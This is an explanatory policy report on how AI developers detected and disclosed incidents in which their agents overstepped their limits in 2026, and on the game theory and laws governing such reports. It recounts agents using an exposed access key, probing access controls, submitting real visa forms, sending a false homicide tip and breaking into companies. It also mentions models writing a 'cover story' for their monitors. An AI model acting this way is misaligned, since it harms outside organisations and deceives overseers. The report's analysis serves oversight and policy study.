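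The government's first account was also too reassuring. When Albanese announced the intrusion, he mentioned three other public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents might have visited, and Marles described the activity on those sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI said that agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian health department and used it to query a reporting system. It also said that a public mapping tool at the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales had returned operational logs and configuration details, and that agents had tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

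These events were minor, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material was meant to be open. But after a three-month delay and a technical briefing from the company, ministers had told the public there was nothing unusual about the events.

A month of validation did not produce a fully accurate report. That weakens the best argument for waiting, that a later message will be more reliable. OpenAI could have sent the same imperfect e-mail in mid-August and corrected it in September.

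### OpenAI's explanation and promises

OpenAI initially attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

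Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should have consulted more people about it. So when OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, seven weeks after announcing its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it apparently still had no settled rule for what to do when its agents entered someone else's system.

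OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, so models there read stored copies of web pages. It says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare agent and alerted staff to review the activity urgently. It is also extending its search of old tests back to November 2025. The company has promised to tell affected bodies immediately, keep them informed, and set up a task force with independent Australian members. The task force will focus on better notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

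There is already one test of the promise to notify faster. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If the clock started when OpenAI recognised the event, this was about 15 times faster than the 29 days it took in the Medicare case. This suggests that the earlier delay reflected the company's priorities and habits more than any technical difficulty. But an executive was about to face Australian lawmakers, so OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly that week. A case from a quieter month, in a country whose government had not complained, would be better evidence.

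### The hearing and the review

Altman declined to appear at the hearing. Kwon called the intrusions accidental and "not super sophisticated". Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

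Separately, the prime minister's department ran a rapid review with Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and several other bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety events within a fixed time, but Albanese presented this as a firm plan to legislate in 2027. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

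Albanese had said that the inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach before OpenAI revealed it. The government could have shortened this delay without waiting for OpenAI, because the server was its own and the agent's commands passed through it. Hugging Face, a private company, noticed intruders in its own systems within days. Services Australia, whose own conduct was at issue, took part in the review, and outsiders cannot check what the review concluded about that conduct.

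Albanese had announced that officials would consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. But the federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Other cases of 2026

No other government has released papers like Australia's, so the remaining cases have large gaps.

In July, in one of its two sets of disclosures, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It discovered this by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that Anthropic did not identify the organisations.

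The October disclosures concerned models that acted on real government websites. One model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa form. When the practice version did not load, it found the real form online and submitted that, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. All 20 applications were incomplete. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. The White House responded to the October disclosures by telling developers to report incidents immediately.

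Philadelphia police received the tip as soon as the model sent it, but they did not learn for two months that an AI system had written it. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and knowing its source would be enough to prevent both.

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, in at least some cases by guessing login credentials. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). It is not public when the laboratory told Google or whether either told a government. Outside testing adds another party to the reporting process, since the laboratory may have held the logs while Google had the best understanding of the model.

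All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September; national bodies knew on about 19 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Reportedly before 21 July; exact dates unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
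| Anthropic: three organisations entered during cybersecurity tests | Unknown | By July | European Commission, before the public; exact date unknown | July |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May (1 form) and August (19 forms) | Unknown | By October; exact date unknown | October |
| Google: three companies entered by Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 October, after a newspaper asked |

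Detection was the longest delay in all three cases where the dates allow a comparison. In the Philadelphia case, detection took at least seven weeks, even if the model sent the tip on the last day of July, while notification took two or three weeks at most. OpenAI recognized its own role in the Hugging Face incident nine days after the company's systems were first compromised, then reportedly told governments within about a day. In the Medicare case, notification was also very slow, though detection took longer.

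A legal deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident would therefore have affected only the smaller part of the wait in each case. It would have helped Australia considerably, helped Philadelphia a little and made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case. Gemini might be an exception, because Google said nothing publicly for two months and then answered a journalist, which looks more like a decision about disclosure than a failure to notice. But Google may have told some government privately during those months.

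Uptake time has been measured only in Australia. It may be short in Washington, where the companies have established contacts, and much longer in a city police department or a small country's health ministry, but the table has no data to confirm this.

### Looking back through old logs

The table covers eight incidents, counting Anthropic's three test intrusions separately and Gemini's three companies as one. Developers found four of them, the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's three, only by reviewing old records. They probably found the false tip and the visa forms the same way, since a live alarm would be unlikely to take two months to go off. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion through a security alert and the victim's evidence. It is unknown how Google or the laboratory learned of the Gemini case.

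In a retrospective review, staff decide what behaviour to look for, then search stored transcripts of what agents wrote and did, now mostly with software or other AI models. They read the suspicious cases closely, work out which outside system the agent interacted with, and find out who owns it. Searching billions of transcripts is a large project, even though checking one takes seconds.

Incidents are too rare to find reliably by reading a few transcripts at random. Anthropic found three in about 141,000 runs. If each incident was in a single run, someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the three, and would have needed to read about 29,000 to have an even chance. A government inspector with a week's access to a company's logs would therefore need search tools, and would need to know what to search for.

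What companies choose to search for also limits what they find. Anthropic's July announcement concerned cybersecurity tests, where staff would expect a model to try to break into systems. The models that submitted the visa forms and the false tip did so by filling in public web pages they had found, which involves no hacking. A search for stolen passwords or scans of other people's servers would have missed both. OpenAI's first pass through the Medicare records apparently missed the credentials.

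The reviews also make detection delays hard to interpret. If a company searches a year of old records in a single day, and the incidents are spread evenly over that year, the average detection delay will be six months, however good the company's monitoring has since become. The delay depends mainly on when the company decided to search and how far back it went. OpenAI's extended search is likely to produce some very long delays, because an event from November 2025 would already be about eleven months old at the time of the Sydney hearing. Those delays would be a poor guide to how fast the company would notice a new incident now.

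An opposite error makes the average delay in the table too short. The table omits incidents that nobody has found, and their delays are still growing. The size of the error depends on how many incidents remain undiscovered, which no one knows.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both began their reviews because agents had broken into Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and announced it. If those agents had broken into a company that kept poor records, OpenAI might have had no reason to open its June logs, and the Australian government might still not know about the Medicare intrusion. The cases in the table are less independent than they look, because Hugging Face's good security led to the discovery of several of the others.

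The table also cannot be used to rank the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for seven of the eight incidents, but they are also the two that have described large searches of their own records.

These cases are hard to extrapolate to an emergency because none of them did serious damage. If an agent cut off a city's water, residents would notice at once, but the developer could still need days to recognise its own agent as the cause, as OpenAI did in July. A dangerous agent that did no visible damage while it prepared could go unnoticed for longer than the Medicare agent, particularly if it tried to hide. There is no sign that the Medicare agent tried to.

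Extrapolating to a catastrophe is a little easier for governments, because an office that checks its public inbox once a day would see a report of a catastrophe no sooner than any other message.

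## How missing information disrupts a coordinated response

A late warning does harm only if an earlier one would have changed someone's decision. The table divides a high-level response into seven decisions, for a crisis that an AI agent caused or may have caused.

| Decision | Fact needed | Who has it | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a crisis? | Whether separate events share a cause | Victims, for the visible damage; the developer, for the rest | Inaction, or alarm over a coincidence |
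| How bad is it? | What the agent has reached and what it can do | Each victim, for its own systems; the developer, for the rest | A response that is too weak or too strong |
| Whose system caused it? | A match between traces at the victim and a developer's records | Victim and developer, half each | The wrong target |
| Who has authority? | Which laws apply and where the computers are | Governments; cloud companies | Delay, or conflicting orders |
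| Which measure fits? | How to stop the agent, and what else will stop with it | The developer and its cloud provider | A measure that fails or does more harm than the agent |
| What should the public hear? | What investigators have established, and what people can do | Whoever is investigating | Panic, or false reassurance |
| When can the response end? | Whether every copy has stopped | The developer | Ending too early, or keeping costly measures too long |

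People can usually recognize a crisis from visible damage, but they may miss one when the damage is scattered. In July, the Philadelphia police received one false tip from a model. If police in 50 cities had each received one in the same week, each department would have known about one tip, and only the developer could have known about all 50.

Victims also know only their own losses and may not know who caused them. If a government had acted on Hugging Face's evidence in mid-July, it might have accused another country while OpenAI's tests continued.

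The question of authority is different, because a developer can do little to settle it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that authority tends to concentrate for a while during a crisis. If others accept their authority as legitimate, officials can decide quickly, but if others contest it, the response fragments or stalls.

Officials choosing a measure need to know what else it will switch off. If a dangerous agent runs on a model that hospitals also use, an order to shut down the model will cut off the hospitals too, but the developer has the list of customers. The Commerce Department's action in June was aimed at foreign users, but two Anthropic models became unavailable to everyone.

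Governments may depend on the developer most when deciding whether to end the response, because someone has to confirm that none of the affected models is still running. If ministers had lifted emergency measures in July, when OpenAI first believed it had shut those models down, they would have acted six days too early, because one version was still in use.

### Why telling one agency is not enough

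A developer could give one agency all these facts and the response could still fail. The agency may have the power to make only one of the decisions. Services Australia, for example, could secure its own server but not warn other countries. Each government's best measure may also depend on what other governments do.

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers in Canada and Japan. If both governments shut down the affected data centres, the agent has no servers left to run on, and each government gains 4. If only Canada acts, the agent keeps running in Japan. Canada has cut off its own businesses without stopping it, and loses 6. A government that waits gets 0.

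Let p be the chance, in Canada's view, that Japan will act. Canada's expected result from acting is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

which is at least 0 only if p is 0.6 or more. The same holds for Japan.

Both governments may know all about the agent and still wait. If Canada thinks there is only an even chance that Japan has received the warning and will act on it, acting has an expected result of −1. Japan may be making the same calculation. More details about the agent would not help either government, because neither knows whether the other has received the warning and will act.

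A developer can create this situation by warning governments one at a time, in confidence. OpenAI reportedly told Washington and Brussels about the Hugging Face intrusion before announcing it publicly, but it is unclear whether either knew that OpenAI had told the other. The public announcement gave both the same information and let each see that the other had it. That is close to common knowledge, but the announcement also informed everyone else, including anyone who might want to exploit the situation.

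Even if Canada writes to Japan and Japan confirms that it received the message, that may not be enough for them to coordinate, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In his game, only one of the two players learns the true situation. If there is something to report, that player's computer automatically sends a message, the other computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost.

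Suppose each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, escapes of this kind are rare, and neither government wants to act if there is no agent.

- Japan has received nothing. There is probably no agent, so Japan waits.
- Canada knows about the agent and has sent a message, but no reply has come. Either Canada's message got lost (a chance of 0.1), in which case Japan is waiting, or Japan's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Japan received the message is therefore 0.09/0.19, or 47 percent. This is below 60 percent, so Canada waits.
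- Japan has received the message and replied, but has heard nothing more. Either its reply got lost, in which case Canada is waiting, or Canada's next message did. The chance that Canada will act is again at most 47 percent, so Japan waits.

The same reasoning applies after 50 confirmations. A more reliable line makes a long exchange more likely, but the figure never reaches 50 percent. Rubinstein concluded that any finite chain of "I know that you know" can leave the players in a very different position from common knowledge.

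This result is strange, and real governments would find it easier to act for several reasons that the game leaves out. Officials do not reason through 50 steps, and a phone call in which both sides promise to act removes most practical doubt. The governments also do not have to act simultaneously. If Canada acts publicly and Japan still has time to follow, Japan will prefer a payoff of 4 to 0, so Canada can safely go first. Acting in sequence does not help, however, if the agent can move in minutes.

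The confirmations cause much of the trouble. If the two governments had agreed beforehand to act on a single message with no reply, Canada's expected payoff from acting would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, and Japan would know that Canada was acting once it received the message. A third party could also help them coordinate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players on equal terms, and they can coordinate as long as few enough messages fail. With the numbers used here, an international body that warned both governments at once could lose up to 40 percent of its messages and they could still coordinate, provided each expected the other to act on the warning.

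*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem remains when the game has more realistic timing and several players who meet publicly but never all together. A foreign minister who spends the first night of a crisis calling one counterpart after another is in much the same position as those players.

The game also assumes that both governments want the same outcome and believe the same warning. A government that suspects a rival of inventing the threat has another reason to wait, and no number of confirmations will remove that suspicion.

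### Plans that nobody else has seen

How another government or company will respond depends partly on its plans, and most have not shared theirs. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how different institutions would respond together if prevention failed.

The paper makes a conceptual argument based on existing research. It discusses the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but does not systematically code or compare them. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies it cites date from 2023 and 2025, and its reference for DeepMind's thresholds leads to a Meta document. Its findings are best read as one researcher's informed judgement about policies that may have changed since.

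Mengesha finds that the companies' policies contain clear internal triggers. When a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, the company must strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model, and a named body decides. But the policies treat each hazard separately and focus on the company itself. They have no explicit trigger for cyberattacks that go on to disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or for a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. In a crisis, companies and governments would be discussing such cases for the first time, or without knowing each other's reasoning.

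The paper has less evidence about governments. It does not examine any country's plan for an AI emergency, and it takes its models from other fields, such as the US agencies that each coordinate protection for one sector of the economy and the standard scale for classifying nuclear accidents. The conclusion that AI has no agreed path for escalating a warning is plausible, but Mengesha mostly asserts it for governments rather than demonstrating it.

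The paper's most direct evidence that missing facts can prevent cooperation comes from experiments on climate change. Players could pay to keep their group from crossing a threshold that meant catastrophe for all of them. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. Governments may behave differently from players in a laboratory, but ministers who cannot find out how dangerous a model is would face a similar uncertainty.

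Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and with what resources. The registry would compare the plans and identify gaps and overlaps. Organizations with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and an organization that failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met could forfeit a bond. A country could start with a few scenarios, willing participants and regular exercises, without waiting for a global agreement.

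In the example of Canada and Japan, a registry that both governments could read would raise p, but neither government would learn from it that an agent had escaped. Under a plan that begins "if a model leaves the developer's control", someone still has to report that one has, and whoever decides whether to keep the bond would need the developer's logs to check when the trigger was met. Mengesha also expects some bodies might file impressive plans they cannot or will not carry out, and others might mistake a filed plan for real preparation.

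### The outages of November 2026

In the week to 17 November 2026, American officials had to explain a series of failures while private companies held most of the evidence. Microsoft's e-mail and office services went down on Thursday 12 November. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on Monday, and Apple, Marriott and a classified NSA network followed on Tuesday, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

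Whether the outages looked like a crisis depended on the period examined. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year. But Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, adds that the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, when five would be typical. The head of one technology company thought it statistically improbable that the outages were pure coincidence, while the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that people see patterns everywhere and tend to read coincidences as conspiracies.

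Reporters and lawmakers asked whether the failures were connected, whether they were an attack, and whether AI had caused them. The last question could refer to hackers using AI, an agent acting by itself, AI writing faulty code, or engineers breaking old systems while rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials could truthfully deny an AI attack while blaming the rush to patch, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, did roughly that.

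*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News on the Monday evening that he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack and the incidents were unrelated. He also said he believed "it's the SI", meaning AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Mullin's department, had told him that it saw no network traffic suggesting an attack. The AI theory came from "one guy that's very smart with tech", who had briefed him about three hours before the interview, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). Mullin did not name the man or explain how he arrived at 98 percent.

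At a House hearing two days later, Mullin, Clayton and the FBI's deputy director all said they had found no sign of an attack. Their departments had examined the incidents themselves, but Mullin's had also contacted private industry and Clayton's had consulted private-sector experts, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that companies kept saying they did not know the cause but knew it was not an attack. "And if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" he asked in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). His objection is slightly too strong, because a company can sometimes rule out one cause without knowing the actual one, but the evidence it needs depends on the cause. Network traffic is fairly good evidence about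 outside intruders but much weaker evidence about an AI agent that the company has allowed to change its systems, because such an agent need not break in. To rule out an agent, officials needed the company's own record of who or what had made each change. Microsoft said that agents had not caused its outage, but the public could not verify this.

Asking the AI developers would not have settled the matter quickly either. In July OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's systems, so an honest denial from a developer on 14 November would have meant only that the developer had not found anything yet.

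The FAA's failure is the best documented. At about 3.30 p.m. on 13 November, radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Flights resumed at 8.15 p.m. Four days later, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was still unclear about the root cause. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that on 30 November, 17 days after the failure, the contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router. The FAA had not independently confirmed this when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

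Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the newly installed device, replied that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, and that the requested software change concerned another manufacturer's router. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports both companies' positions. Each company had technical facts that the government needed and a commercial reason to see the fault elsewhere. An AI developer and the customer running its agent could easily have the same dispute.

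The safety response nevertheless worked. According to Mullin, more than 4,000 planes landed without an incident (Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The FAA could stop departures knowing only that controllers could not rely on their signals. Before departures could resume, technicians had to find and contain the immediate problem, which took under five hours. Neither step required knowing the root cause. The FAA also stopped installing new routers from HPE's subsidiary during the investigation, a precaution that does little harm even if the routers turn out not to be at fault.

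Officials did worst at informing the public. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* that there were partial explanations and anonymous briefings instead of a single account, while shoppers bought up essentials and rumours of a coming blackout spread. A reporter asked California's governor whether people should stock up on food and toilet paper. A fuller early account from the companies might have calmed people, but so might a single official who said plainly what was and wasn't known.

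### Facts nobody had, and facts nobody used

Much of the delay in November was not information asymmetry in the strict sense, because L3Harris was still investigating for most of those 17 days and may not have known the answer. Even the people who run a system can be badly wrong at first. When the internet company Cloudflare had a large outage in November 2025, its chief executive suspected an attack, but the cause was a file that had unexpectedly doubled in size, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. If Cloudflare had been required to share information immediately, it would have passed on that mistaken suspicion.

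The government owned the NSA's network, so if Congress was poorly informed about the NSA, a private company was not the cause. Congressman Dan Goldman repeatedly asked Clayton whether internal updates had caused the outage, and Clayton would say only that there was no indication of an outside attacker. Clayton had been more direct with Fox News when the network failed, blaming urgent patches.

The rival explanation, that governments lack the authority, skill or will to respond, also fits part of what happened. CISA had lost staff in 2025 and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since early that year, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. On 19 November the White House removed its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that,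 according to a person familiar with the decision, he lacked the credentials for the job. It also reports Democrats' complaints that the administration had been slow to explain the outages. A stronger CISA might have produced one clear account sooner, but it probably could not have found the router fault much faster than the company that maintains the network.

In some of the summer's AI incidents, too, someone had the important fact but did not act on it or pass it on. OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test go on, and national bodies did not hear for four days about the flaw that Services Australia had confirmed. Better information from a developer would not have helped at those points. Governments' disjointed response to COVID-19 is a much larger example of the same kind of failure.

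Some useful measures don't require anything from the developer. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had taken them. A hospital can disconnect its network, and a bank can restore its records from the last clean copy, without knowing which model attacked them. These measures work against criminals, rogue agents and software bugs, so officials can order them before they agree on the cause.

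### Which decisions depend on the developer

Governments can decide for themselves who is in charge, and they can recognise a crisis if the damage is obvious. Victims can protect their own systems. Officials can give the public an honest first statement if they are willing to say they do not know the cause.

Governments depend on the developer to recognise a crisis that is still hidden or scattered, and to learn how far an agent has gone beyond the victims already known. They also need the developer's information to trace an agent to its maker, unless the agent has left the maker's name behind, as the agents on the German wiki did. They need it too when they want to target only one model or decide whether the danger is over. Cloud companies can fill part of this role because they can see which customer is renting a server and can switch the server off, but they may not know what the customer's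 agents have been doing.

Governments' dependence on the developer tends to grow as a response goes on. In the first hours, they can take broad measures against visible damage without hearing from the developer. But they cannot easily narrow or end those measures without the developer's information, and broad measures are expensive for as long as they last. Stopping every flight for five hours led to thousands of cancellations over the following days. Disconnecting a country's data centres for a week, because nobody knew which servers the agent was using, would cost far more.

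That expense also makes coordination harder. Canada's loss of 6 in the example came from shutting down whole data centres for nothing. If the developer could tell both governments which rented accounts the agent was using, they could close just those accounts. If acting alone then meant a loss of only 1, and success was still worth 4, each government would need to be only 20 percent confident that the other would act, down from 60 percent. Both would have much less reason to wait, even though the developer had told them nothing about each other's intentions.

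## What the law requires companies to report, to whom and how fast

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents to a government, but none clearly covered the escapes and break-ins that became public in 2026. Most define a reportable incident by deaths, injuries or very large losses, and the known 2026 events caused none of these. A company could therefore have met every deadline in the table without sending a report.

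| Regime | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
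| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; for 24-hour reports, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
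| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | Nobody; it is voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | None | CAISSI and the NSA | None |

### The state laws

SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

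1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

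A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

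Developers have to report most of the incidents on this list only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to a death or an injury.

Only the deception category can apply earlier, and the company itself judges whether the risk has become materially higher. In November, Axios' sources described internal models that wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. California law already required a report if a model did this outside a test designed to provoke it and the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company sent one.

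The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four categories. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed its act on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

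The states differ in what starts the reporting period, which may matter more than its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that had the facts but took another month to be certain would be late in Illinois, but in California it could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York's 72 hours run from either a determination or a reasonable belief, and it is unclear from the text which one counts if they are weeks apart. Even under the Illinois rule, a court might have to decide whether an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

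The reports can be very short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires much the same. None of the three laws requires the developer to state whether the system is still running or which other organisations it has reached, the facts ministers would need first. The agencies could add questions about both to their forms.

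Every company above the computing threshold must report, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. A young company with a very capable model and few customers must therefore report but can't be fined for failing to. The fines are also small for companies above the revenue cutoff. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to 3 percent of it, or $300 million.

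Other parts of the laws could give governments information that companies don't volunteer. California lets the public report incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. This is useful because outsiders sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. But the agencies must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so an overworked office could lawfully leave a victim's report unread.

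California and Illinois also protect employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

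Only Illinois will require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies critical safety incidents. They will also see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls, so they might notice that a developer has no serious way of finding incidents. They are not required to check whether the company complies with the separate section of the law on reporting those incidents.

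SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could stop the developer from reporting an incident to the state.

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because the developers operate in all three states. That is probably right for what companies publish about their safety practices. For incidents, it means the whole country has the same high threshold for reporting.

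### Federal policy in the United States

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Other rules cover some cases, as CNA explained in September. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and federal statutes add duties for some companies in health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

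A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under any of these rules if no data was stolen, investors are unaffected and no consumers are harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their incidents happened, so the rule for listed companies did not apply to them. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

Criminal law is not much help either. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. Prosecutors could try to argue that the company recklessly allowed the misconduct, but this would only punish an incident that prosecutors already knew about.

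The administration began to fill the gap in October 2026, mostly without new law. On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

After Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false police tip, the task force said that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm was "not optional" and was a critical national security duty. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the task force did not specify any penalties.

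A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, but companies may obey anyway. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models even though no licensing law existed, so a developer could reasonably expect trouble if it stayed silent. Such a duty is weak because it is vague. "Immediately" could mean an hour after the first alert or an hour after the company is certain, and a developer that does not know the consequences of a report has a reason to prefer the later deadline.

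At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how developers should notify the federal government of hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa forms as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reports. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, MeriTalk reports.

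In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Trump described its principles as "morally binding".

The most precise federal text is voluntary. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing advanced agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. According to The Vanguard USA, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

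An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. According to Hoefer's account of the guidance, a control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions are far broader than those in the state laws because they depend on what the agent did, not on how many people it hurt.

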